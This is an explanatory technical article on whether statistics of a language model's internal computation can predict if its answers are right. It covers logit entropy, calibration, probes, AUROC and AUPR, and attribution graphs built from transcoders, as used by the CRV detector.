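# Predicting whether a language model's output is correct from statistics of its internal computation

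## Correctness, confidence and how a detector is scored

A large language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Users usually don't know the correct answer. One way to decide whether to trust the model's answer is to measure what happened inside the model while it produced it. Interpretability researchers can draw that computation as an attribution graph, a map of which internal parts influenced which others, and summarise the graph in a few dozen numbers called graph statistics. They then train a small classifier on the statistics of outputs already marked right or wrong, and use it to flag errors in new ones. But hard questions, long answers and low-confidence answers go wrong more often anyway, and anyone can identify those without examining the model's internal computation. Graph statistics are therefore worth computing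 only if adding them to difficulty, length and the model's confidence improves the prediction.

### The forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers; one trip from prompt to prediction is a forward pass. Every layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network"). In the attention block, each of several heads computes weights over the tokens so far and brings across a weighted mix of their vectors. The MLP block then processes each token's position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector that came in:

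h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a final matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A decoding rule picks the next token, the model appends it to the text, and the whole pass runs again. Because each block adds its output to the hidden state, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the final logits as a sum of separate contributions from the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the original token, with the rescaling in layer normalisation held fixed. Tracing a computation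 depends on this sum, which shows how much one part of the model contributed to the logit for a token such as "42".

### Logit entropy

The simplest internal number is the spread of the next-token distribution, or logit entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model splits its probability over three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is about 0.80 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; papers that use base 2 give H in bits. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, H drops to about 0.11 nats, and an even three-way split gives 1.10. For an answer of many tokens, researchers usually average H over the tokens.

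Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 0.98 to "Sydney", the entropy is 0.11, the same as if it had assigned 0.98 to the correct answer, "Canberra".

Real models make confident mistakes often enough to matter. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports factual questions that a model answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong, with high certainty, when the prompt is reworded. Such cases occurred at rates between 9% and 43% across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and lack of knowledge can't explain them. Confidence can also fail to distinguish correct code from incorrect code, because the model assigns probabilities to individual tokens while correctness depends on what the finished program does. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya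 and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that a model wrote for the same task with about the same average token confidence. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes the tests, but the other compares only neighbours and fails.

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits when the right answer was "B". Five further samples on the same question were D, A, B, D and C. These samples would be unlikely if the model had assigned "D" a probability near 1, so the reported entropy of zero may be wrong.

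Entropy can be high even when a model's likely answers all mean the same thing, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different tokens. The usual fix is semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. But semantic entropy is also low when a model repeats the same false answer every time, which can happen. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and found a mean of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a gap smaller than the spread within either group.

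### Correctness, confidence and calibration

Correctness depends on both the output and the world, and someone has to choose a criterion for judging it, such as an exact match with a reference answer, passing a set of unit tests, or a verdict from a human or a stronger model. The choice affects which outputs are labelled correct. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a true sentence can still count as a hallucination if the task was to answer from a given document and the document doesn't support it. A detector that does well when outputs are labelled by whether they are true may do badly when they are labelled by whether the document supports them.

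Confidence is a property of the model, whether or not anyone checks the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three forms of it: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, a figure it writes when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can conflict within one model, so a claim that some signal "beats confidence" means little unless we know which form it was compared with.

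A predictor is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.30. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figure in the public reports for recent releases in nine model families.

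A model's confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help identify the wrong 30%. Rathnasuriya and Yang found something similar with code. Rescaling the models' confidence after the fact made the probabilities much more accurate on average, yet the rescaled scores predicted little beyond the overall pass rate. A score meant to find errors should be judged first on whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones.

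### Probes and levels of access

A detector's inputs depend on how much of the model its builder can access. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: black-box methods use the generated text or the final logits, gray-box methods use hidden states, and white-box methods use a trace of the computation, such as an attribution graph. These labels are not standard. Agnimo and colleagues call any method that needs logits "white-box", so the same entropy score is black-box in one paper and white-box in the other. "Output only", "hidden states" and "traced computation" are less ambiguous names for the three levels.

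Even at the output level, it matters whether a supervisor sees token probabilities along with the text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) uses the example of a question about the findings of "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study". The honest response is to give the study's conclusion if it exists and to decline if it doesn't. A supervisor who sees only a fluent summary and can't look the study up can't tell whether it exists. Token probabilities offer a second source of evidence.

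The standard tool for predicting correctness from hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and returns a score, typically σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, label each of its answers right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They fit the weights w and the constant b so that the score separates right answers from wrong ones, then test the probe on questions they didn't use for fitting.

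Probes can predict correctness surprisingly well, but it isn't always clear what they detect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, and predicts whether the code will pass its tests. The probe scores 0.881 on the ranking scale explained below, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone scores 0.657. The probe can't be detecting a bug, because there is no code yet. It must be detecting something about the task, or about how well this model does on similar tasks, and difficulty is the obvious candidate.

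In principle, deeper access can only help, because each level contains everything in the one above it. The component outputs add up to the hidden state, and the final hidden state fixes the logits. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders methods of measuring uncertainty along these lines, and gives a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agree on a wrong result while the hidden state still lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. But the ordering applies to the complete data. A few dozen graph statistics discard nearly all of the graph, and a probe with thousands of weights and a handful of labelled errors may fit noise. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular white-box detector beats a particular black-box one.

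### Scoring a ranking

Take five answers, two of them wrong, and a detector that gives each a suspicion score.

| Answer | Suspicion score | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | correct |
| B | 0.7 | wrong |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | correct |
| E | 0.2 | correct |

Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one makes six pairs. B and C both score above D and E but below A, so the detector puts four of the six pairs in the right order. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct output. Ties count as half, so a constant score gets 0.5.

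An AUROC below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Mason and Anand asked models from four families how confident they were, and the stated confidence separated accurate from inaccurate answers with an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36. The models gave their highest figures on plausible fabrications. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72. Training can also reverse the ranking. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured a model's token confidence before it began reasoning and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model and 0.320 for a version further trained by reinforcement learning.

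AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four small models to judge whether a proposed answer to a medical exam question was right. On textbook-style questions the mean AUROC was 0.775, while a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.488, about the same as guessing. The raw scores were poorly calibrated as probabilities, with a mean calibration error of 0.341 over all the writing styles tested. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve, reduced the error to 0.135. Because a rising curve changes the scores but not their order, it can correct bad calibration, given some labelled data, but not a bad ranking.

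Using a detector requires choosing a threshold. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95% recall) is the share of correct outputs that the detector flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the errors, so a lower value is better. The table has only two errors, so the detector must catch both, which puts the threshold at 0.6. At that threshold it also flags answer A, one of the three correct answers, so FPR@95 is 0.33.

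AUPR (area under the precision–recall curve) is computed from precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged. If the detector flags answers in order down the table, it catches B after two flags, for a precision of 1/2, and C after three, for a precision of 2/3. Averaging the two precisions gives an AUPR of about 0.58. The baseline for comparison is the share of all outputs that are wrong (the base rate), here 2/5, because a detector with no information has an AUPR of about the base rate. When Zhao and colleagues ran a dummy classifier on arithmetic steps, of which 1.2% were wrong, its AUPR was 0.012. On school word problems, with 6.6% of steps wrong, it was 0.065.

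### When errors are rare

If each correct answer in the table is replaced by ten copies with the same score, the detector puts 40 of 60 pairs in the right order, so AUROC is still 0.67, and FPR@95 is still 0.33. But ten correct answers now rank above B, so precision falls to 1/11 at the first error and 2/12 at the second, and AUPR drops from 0.58 to 0.13 even though the detector hasn't changed. This effect doesn't appear in many test sets because their builders balance them. In Mishra and colleagues' data, exactly half of the answers are wrong.

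The general rule follows from counting. If a fraction b of outputs are wrong, and a detector catches a share t of the errors while flagging a share f of the correct outputs, then

precision = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

A detector that catches 95% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers would normally have an AUROC above 0.9. If 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, it finds 95 of the 100 errors and raises 990 false alarms, so about one flag in eleven marks a real error. For half the flags to mark real errors, the detector would have to flag less than 1% of correct answers.

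Ten wasted checks per error may be acceptable if a flag triggers an automatic recheck that takes little compute, but probably not if it stops a program or calls in a doctor. Mason and Anand account for checking effort by scoring a detector on how well it does when a checker can examine only 10%, 20% or 30% of outputs. At each of these limits, token entropy beat the best signal they could extract from the text alone by between 2.5 and 3.9 percentage points.

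## How a model's computation is turned into graph statistics

Zhao and colleagues' detector, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), uses graph statistics to judge each step of the solutions that Llama 3.1 8B writes. The attribution graphs come from a technique developed at Anthropic, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used in *Circuit Tracing* to study single prompts by hand. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that reading a graph by hand takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, so checking thousands of outputs requires numbers that a program can extract.

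### Transcoders

The MLP blocks are the hardest part of a model to trace. Their individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated concepts, and their outputs aren't a simple sum of contributions from their inputs. The usual solution is to train a transcoder for each block, a much wider network that produces nearly the same output from the same input while using only a few of its units at a time. For a hidden state x entering the block, a transcoder of the kind used in CRV computes

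z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line gives every feature a score, keeps the k largest scores as activations, and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each active feature's output vector by its activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP block's real output y.

Each of CRV's 32 transcoders has 131,072 features, 32 times the length of the hidden state. With k = 128, at most about one feature in a thousand is active at any token. A sparse autoencoder has a similar design but reproduces its input, so it only separates out what a hidden state contains. A transcoder also captures what the MLP block does to the hidden state, which is needed to trace the computation.

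Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", they found features that were active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, which raised the probability of answers ending in 5. CRV's classifier receives counts, averages and measures of the graph's shape, but no information about what the features stand for. It would treat a "6 plus 9" feature and a "basketball" feature the same way if they had the same activation, layer and connections.

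### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP block with its transcoder produces a replacement model that only roughly reproduces the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features in total. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. They excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

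To trace a particular prompt, they make the copy exact. They first run the original model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the layer normalisation denominators, and the difference between each MLP block's output and the transcoder's version of it. They then hold these values fixed and add the differences to the transcoders' outputs. The resulting local replacement model has the same hidden states and logits as the original on that prompt. The only nonlinear step left is the rule that decides which features are active.

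The copy can match the original exactly on one prompt and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They tested this by making the same small change inside both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the mismatch grew considerably over the following layers.

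### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model. It has nodes for the tokens in the text, for each active feature at each token position, for the most likely output tokens, and for the recorded differences. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Between two features s and t, with one transcoder per layer, its weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · d_sᵀ J e_t

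The first factor, a_s, is the activation of the source feature on this prompt. The vector d_s is the source's column of W_dec, the direction in which the source changes the hidden state. The matrix J maps that change at the source's layer and token position to the resulting change at the target's. It adds up every route through the attention heads and through the connections that skip past a block, with the attention weights held at their recorded values. It leaves out routes through other MLP blocks because the features in those blocks are separate nodes. The vector e_t is the target's row of W_enc, the direction in the hidden state that the target responds to.

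If a_s is 3 and the product of the other factors is 0.5, the edge has a weight of 1.5. Since every step between features is now linear, the target's score is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant bias terms. A feature with incoming edges of 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 has a score of 2.0 before bias, and the negative edge comes from a source that suppresses the feature. Edges from text tokens use the token's vector in place of a_s d_s, and edges into an output token use that token's vector in the final matrix in place of e_t.

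Zhao and colleagues built their graphs with an open-source library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. The library includes the ten most likely next tokens as output nodes, or fewer if a smaller set already has 95% of the probability.

### Error nodes

The recorded differences become error nodes, one for each layer and token position. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't account for where they come from. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest runs, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

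Errors of that size add up when a route passes through many layers. One measure of their effect is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at tokens in the text rather than at error nodes. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own MLP block and all later ones. With per-layer transcoders, the kind CRV uses, the score was 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of the influence in that graph started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

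In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to lines of computer code. They divide the total weight of edges leaving error nodes by the total weight of edges leaving features, and expect a high ratio to mean that the model is relying on opaque shortcuts instead of interpretable steps. But the ratio also rises when the text is unlike anything in the transcoder's training data, even if the model responds as intended. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude correctly refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, although nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

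### Pruning

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is to delete the ones that matter least. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. In the resulting matrix M, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. Multiplying M by itself gives the shares that arrive over routes of two edges, M³ gives those over three, and so on. The sum over all routes is

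B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

If node A supplies 60% of node B's input, and B supplies 50% of the output's input, then A's influence on the output through B is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A node's total influence is the sum over all its routes to the output, averaged over the output tokens and weighted by their probabilities. Influence is calculated from absolute values, so a feature that strongly opposes the chosen token scores as high as one that strongly supports it.

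The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then does the same with the edges, usually with a threshold of 98%. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Some evidence supports ranking by influence. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted the effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. They chose the thresholds, which they call arbitrary, by hand to keep the graphs small enough to read.

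### The three families of statistics

CRV computes most of its statistics on the pruned graph. Zhao and colleagues sort them into three families and give a hypothesis about what each might show.

| Family | Statistics | What they might signal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Active features before pruning; feature nodes and error nodes left after pruning; probability of the top token; logit entropy | How complex and how uncertain the computation is |
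| Node | Mean influence of all nodes; total and mean influence of error nodes; mean, maximum and standard deviation of feature activations; active features in each layer | Whether a few strong features or many weak ones drive the output, how much is unexplained, and at what depth the work happens |
| Topological | Number of edges; sum, mean and standard deviation of edge weights; density; mean and maximum of two centrality measures; number of components; mean shortest path within the largest component; shortest path from any text token to any output token | Whether information flows through hubs, breaks up into fragments, or fails to get from the text to the output |

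With one count for each of the 32 layers, this comes to 55 numbers. Two of them, the top probability and the entropy, don't require a graph. They give CRV's classifier the model's confidence in its next token, so comparing CRV with entropy alone can't show how much the graph contributed.

Most of the topological statistics are standard in network analysis. For a graph with N nodes and E edges, density is E / (N(N − 1)), the share of possible directed edges that are present. Edges in an attribution graph only run forwards, so its density can't exceed 0.5. A node's degree centrality is its number of edges, usually divided by N − 1. Its betweenness centrality is the number of shortest paths between other pairs of nodes that pass through it. If a pair has several shortest paths, each counts as a fraction. A component is a group of nodes that are connected when edge direction is ignored. He and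 colleagues add the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are connected to each other, averaged over the nodes.

Zhao and colleagues expected low density or many components to indicate a breakdown in the flow of information. They hoped the shortest path from the text to the output would be especially informative, and suggested that a long or missing path might mean the model is ignoring its instructions. For other statistics, it is less clear whether a high value suggests a correct or an incorrect step. For example, a very high maximum activation might mean that one decisive feature produced the step, but that feature could be right or wrong.

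### A toy graph

Suppose a graph has five nodes: a text token T, three features A, B and C, and an output token L. Its edges are T→A, A→B, B→L, T→C and C→L. The shortest path from T to L has two edges and goes through C, while the longest has three and goes through A and B. The graph has 5 of the 20 possible directed edges, so its density is 0.25.

Suppose the edge C→L is weak and falls just below the pruning threshold. The table shows the effects of deleting only that edge and of deleting the whole node C. Betweenness is given as a plain count.

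| Statistic | Full graph | Without edge C→L | Without node C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Density | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shortest path, T to L | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Longest path, T to L | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Components | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest betweenness | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A single pruning decision lengthens the shortest path by half and doubles the highest betweenness, without any change in the model's computation. The density depends on whether the program removes C along with its edge. The longest path and the number of components stay the same.

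The shortest path is even more fragile in a real graph. The text's last token connects directly to the output through the hidden state, which skips past every block, so the shortest path in the unpruned graph is one edge long unless that edge's weight is exactly zero. Any longer value arises because pruning removed the direct edges. CRV also counts paths from any token in the text so far, including tokens in the step it is checking, so the shortest path could be 1 even if the model's output doesn't depend on the question.

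### How the settings change the numbers

Many of these statistics depend as much on the tracing method as on the model. For example, Ameisen and colleagues measured the mean path length from text to output, weighting each path by its influence. For the same model and the same analogy about capital cities, the mean was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The difference arises because models often repeat and strengthen the same information over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph merges into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the model does build up the signal layer by layer, the longer path is closer to what happens.

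The pruning threshold has a large effect on the size of the graph. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues list the number of nodes left at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 137 |
| 0.80 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 27 |

Moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the node count, so a classifier trained at one threshold can't be expected to work at another, and a published node count means little without the threshold. The number of features traced is also limited. CRV traces at most 4,096 features, while the default limit in a public fork of the library, *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, is 7,500.

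Graph size also affects comparisons between outputs. If every node keeps about ten incoming edges, a graph of 100 nodes has a density of 0.10 and a graph of 400 nodes has a density of 0.025, even though their local structure is the same. A LessWrong post, *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, counts small recurring wiring patterns in 99 attribution graphs and finds that the raw scores must be rescaled before graphs can be compared, because they grow with graph size. CRV does not correct most of its statistics for graph size.

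The builder also has to choose a token position, since each graph traces the prediction of one next token. CRV uses the last token of the completed step. The graph then traces the prediction of whatever comes next, which may be just a line break, and the entropy in the list is the model's uncertainty about that token. Zhao and colleagues also tried the last token before the step begins. On arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.925 with the later position and 0.860 with the earlier one. On school word problems, the two were almost the same, at 0.702 and 0.703. Much of the predictive information in the statistics is therefore available before the model makes the mistake, as with the probe that could predict whether code would pass its tests before any code was written.

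The transcoders' training text seems to matter less. When Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders further on chat conversations, the AUROC fell slightly on arithmetic, to 0.914, and rose slightly on word problems, to 0.720.

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph records what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads selected the source token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. Claude chose "(B) 1945", and the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. If the model had attended to the wrong option, the graph might have looked much the same, with a different letter. Such an error could still affect the statistics indirectly, for example through features that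 respond to the model's uncertainty, but the graph would not include the faulty step.

### Does the count of active features measure text length?

CRV's published settings suggest that one of its global statistics, the total number of active features, largely measures the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues do not report this result.

The transcoders keep 128 features per token in each of the model's 32 layers, so each token has 4,096 active features, regardless of the token or the difficulty of the problem. The total is therefore proportional to the number of tokens, and a text of 100 tokens has about 410,000 active features. The count can be slightly lower if some of the 128 highest scores are negative, because the transcoder sets those to zero.

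This could be wrong if Zhao and colleagues counted active features after applying CRV's limit on the number of features in a graph, which is also 4,096. The total would then be the same for almost every step. But they report clearly different distributions of totals for correct and incorrect steps on school word problems, so they probably counted before applying the limit. In that case, the totals differ mainly because the steps differ in length. Readers can check this by plotting the count against the number of tokens, using the data and code that Zhao and colleagues have released.

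Other statistics may have the same problem to a lesser degree. The text behind each graph includes the question and all earlier steps, and each token adds 32 error nodes. At 200 tokens there are 6,400 before pruning, more than the number of features the graph can hold. The number left after pruning could also rise with length, although pruning may remove most of the extra ones. Transcoders that don't fix the number of active features only partly help, because Hanna and colleagues note that this number grows linearly with input length. A total would still need to be divided by the number of tokens to be an informative measure of the computation.

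### What tracing costs

Training the transcoders takes more compute than any other step. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 10 billion tokens of web text, using 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each transcoder has about 1.07 billion weights, so the full set has about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model it imitates.

Zhao and colleagues don't give a training time, but it can be roughly estimated. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Counting six arithmetic operations per weight per training token gives similar figures. By the same count, one pass over CRV's training text would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 32 GPUs, and Zhao and colleagues made four passes.

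Transcoders need training only once per model, and researchers can often use published ones instead, as He and colleagues did for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The graphs, however, must be computed for every output. To find a node's incoming edges, the program runs a backward pass, which works back through the model from that node. CRV runs these passes in batches of 16, so a graph with 4,096 features and up to ten output tokens needs about 257 batched passes. Its three datasets contain about 291,000 steps, which makes roughly 75 million batched passes in all. Zhao and colleagues give no time per graph, but they say CRV takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods based on outputs or hidden states, and they don't propose it for everyday use. Logit entropy takes almost no computation beyond the forward pass that produces the text.

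Several shortcuts reduce the computation or memory needed to build a graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build outwards from the output, tracing the most influential unexpanded node at each step, and stop once they have enough nodes. To prune a graph, He and colleagues use a single backward pass from the output instead of inverting a large matrix, though they still call their line-by-line graphs computationally demanding. The library by Hanna and colleagues keeps most of the transcoder weights on disk and loads them only when required, so one GPU can trace models of up to 14 billion parameters, and small models run on Google's free Colab service. Faster methods estimate a feature's importance from gradients, but Hanna and colleagues consider these estimates less accurate. Replacing exact edges with such estimates would also change the graph, so a classifier trained on the old statistics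 might need retraining.

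## Why internal computation might reveal errors, and why it might not

### Errors as faulty runs of a learned procedure

The case for graph statistics starts from an analogy with debugging. When a program gives a wrong result, a programmer can read its execution trace, a log of the operations it carried out, and look for the one that went wrong. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a language model has learned something like an algorithm for each kind of task, and that a reasoning error is a flaw in how that algorithm ran. They use the attribution graph as an approximate execution trace.

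Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59, and its "6 plus 9" feature stays inactive. Without a strong signal for answers ending in 5, the last digit may depend on many weak features that don't clearly favour any one digit. The graph would probably have weaker edges into the output than the graph of a correct addition.

This method can work in general only if correct runs resemble one another, wrong runs differ from them, and the 55 numbers that summarize each graph preserve that difference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't observe the model's algorithms directly. They suggest that valid solutions to highly structured problems, such as arithmetic, leave especially consistent traces, which would make errors easier to detect there than in word problems. They proposed this explanation after seeing their results, so it needs testing on new tasks.

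If a programmer types the wrong tax rate into a billing program, the program runs normally and its trace has the same shape as a correct program's, but every bill is wrong. By analogy, a graph of a language model's computation could reveal a procedure that ran badly, but perhaps not one that ran correctly on false information.

### Known names and the default refusal

A model's ability to recognise names is one internal mechanism that bears on errors. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and not the other, whatever the type of entity. In the smaller model, a feature for known entities responds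 to "LeBron James", and a feature for unknown entities responds to the invented player "Wilson Brown".

These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the smaller model refused almost every question about unknown entities and also refused to answer when asked about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. Part of the reason is that the "unknown" feature reduces later heads' attention to the name, and those heads normally retrieve facts about the entity.

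Researchers at Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude refused to answer. A graph of the original answer would contain evidence of the error. But CRV's classifier doesn't use the features' meanings, so it could detect this failure only if the failure changed something like the number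 of features or their average activation.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when the model does answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, the best feature predicted whether the answer would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73, before the model had written any of it. In ordinary text, the same feature activates on sentences about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

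### Entropy neurons

Models also have components that adjust confidence almost independently of the answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, a small set of neurons in the last MLP block. These neurons have large output weights, yet they write almost entirely in directions that the final matrix W ignores. They work through the layer normalisation that comes just before W, which divides the hidden state h by a scale s(h). Leaving out constant terms, the logits are

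z = W h / s(h)

If an entropy neuron adds a vector v with W v ≈ 0, the numerator stays about the same while the scale grows:

z′ ≈ z · s(h) / s(h + v)

All the logits shrink by the same factor. For example, if v is at right angles to h and √3 times as long, the scale doubles, and logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67 and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats, but the top token doesn't change.

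To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activation and measured the effect on the model's prediction loss, first letting the normalisation scale adjust and then holding it fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The strongest of these neurons slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model gives a wrong token high probability. When a passage repeated itself and the model gave the next token very high probability, limiting this neuron's activation reduced the entropy of the model's prediction by up to 70%.

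Attribution graphs show this mechanism poorly because they hold the normalisation scale fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that replacing the normalisation in GPT-2 Medium with a linear operation completely disabled its entropy neurons. In an attribution graph, the recorded scale already includes these neurons' effect, so the output entropy is correct. But the features that perform the neurons' function have almost no direct edge to the output, and pruning would probably delete them. Entropy neurons are therefore a better reason to measure output entropy, which needs no graph, than to measure the graph's shape. They also don't explain every change in confidence, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found them much the same before and after post-training, which changes a model's confidence.

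Directions that W mostly ignores can carry other information too. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B passages that contradicted well-known facts, and shuffled the hidden states' components along these directions between tokens in four layers. The share of cases in which the model favoured the passage's answer fell from 0.88 to 0.22, while its accuracy on factual questions without a passage hardly changed. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Hidden states can therefore carry information about how a model is arriving at an answer that their direct effect on the logits doesn't reveal.

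### No fresh evidence about the world

The most general objection is that every internal statistic S is a function of the text and the model's weights. Once we know both, computing S can't change the probability that the answer is correct:

P(correct | text, weights, S) = P(correct | text, weights)

Suppose someone tosses a coin after a model's training has ended, and a user asks the model how the coin landed. If the model answers "heads", its computation is the same whether the coin landed heads or tails, so no statistic of that computation can show whether the answer is correct. Outside sources, such as a search engine or an eyewitness, could supply the missing evidence.

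This limits what a detector can achieve, but internal statistics can still be useful. The weights store a lot of information about the world that a small classifier reading only the text can't access. If a model writes "Sydney" while some of its features favour "Canberra", a graph statistic could reflect the conflict. The statistic would make information already in the weights easier to use.
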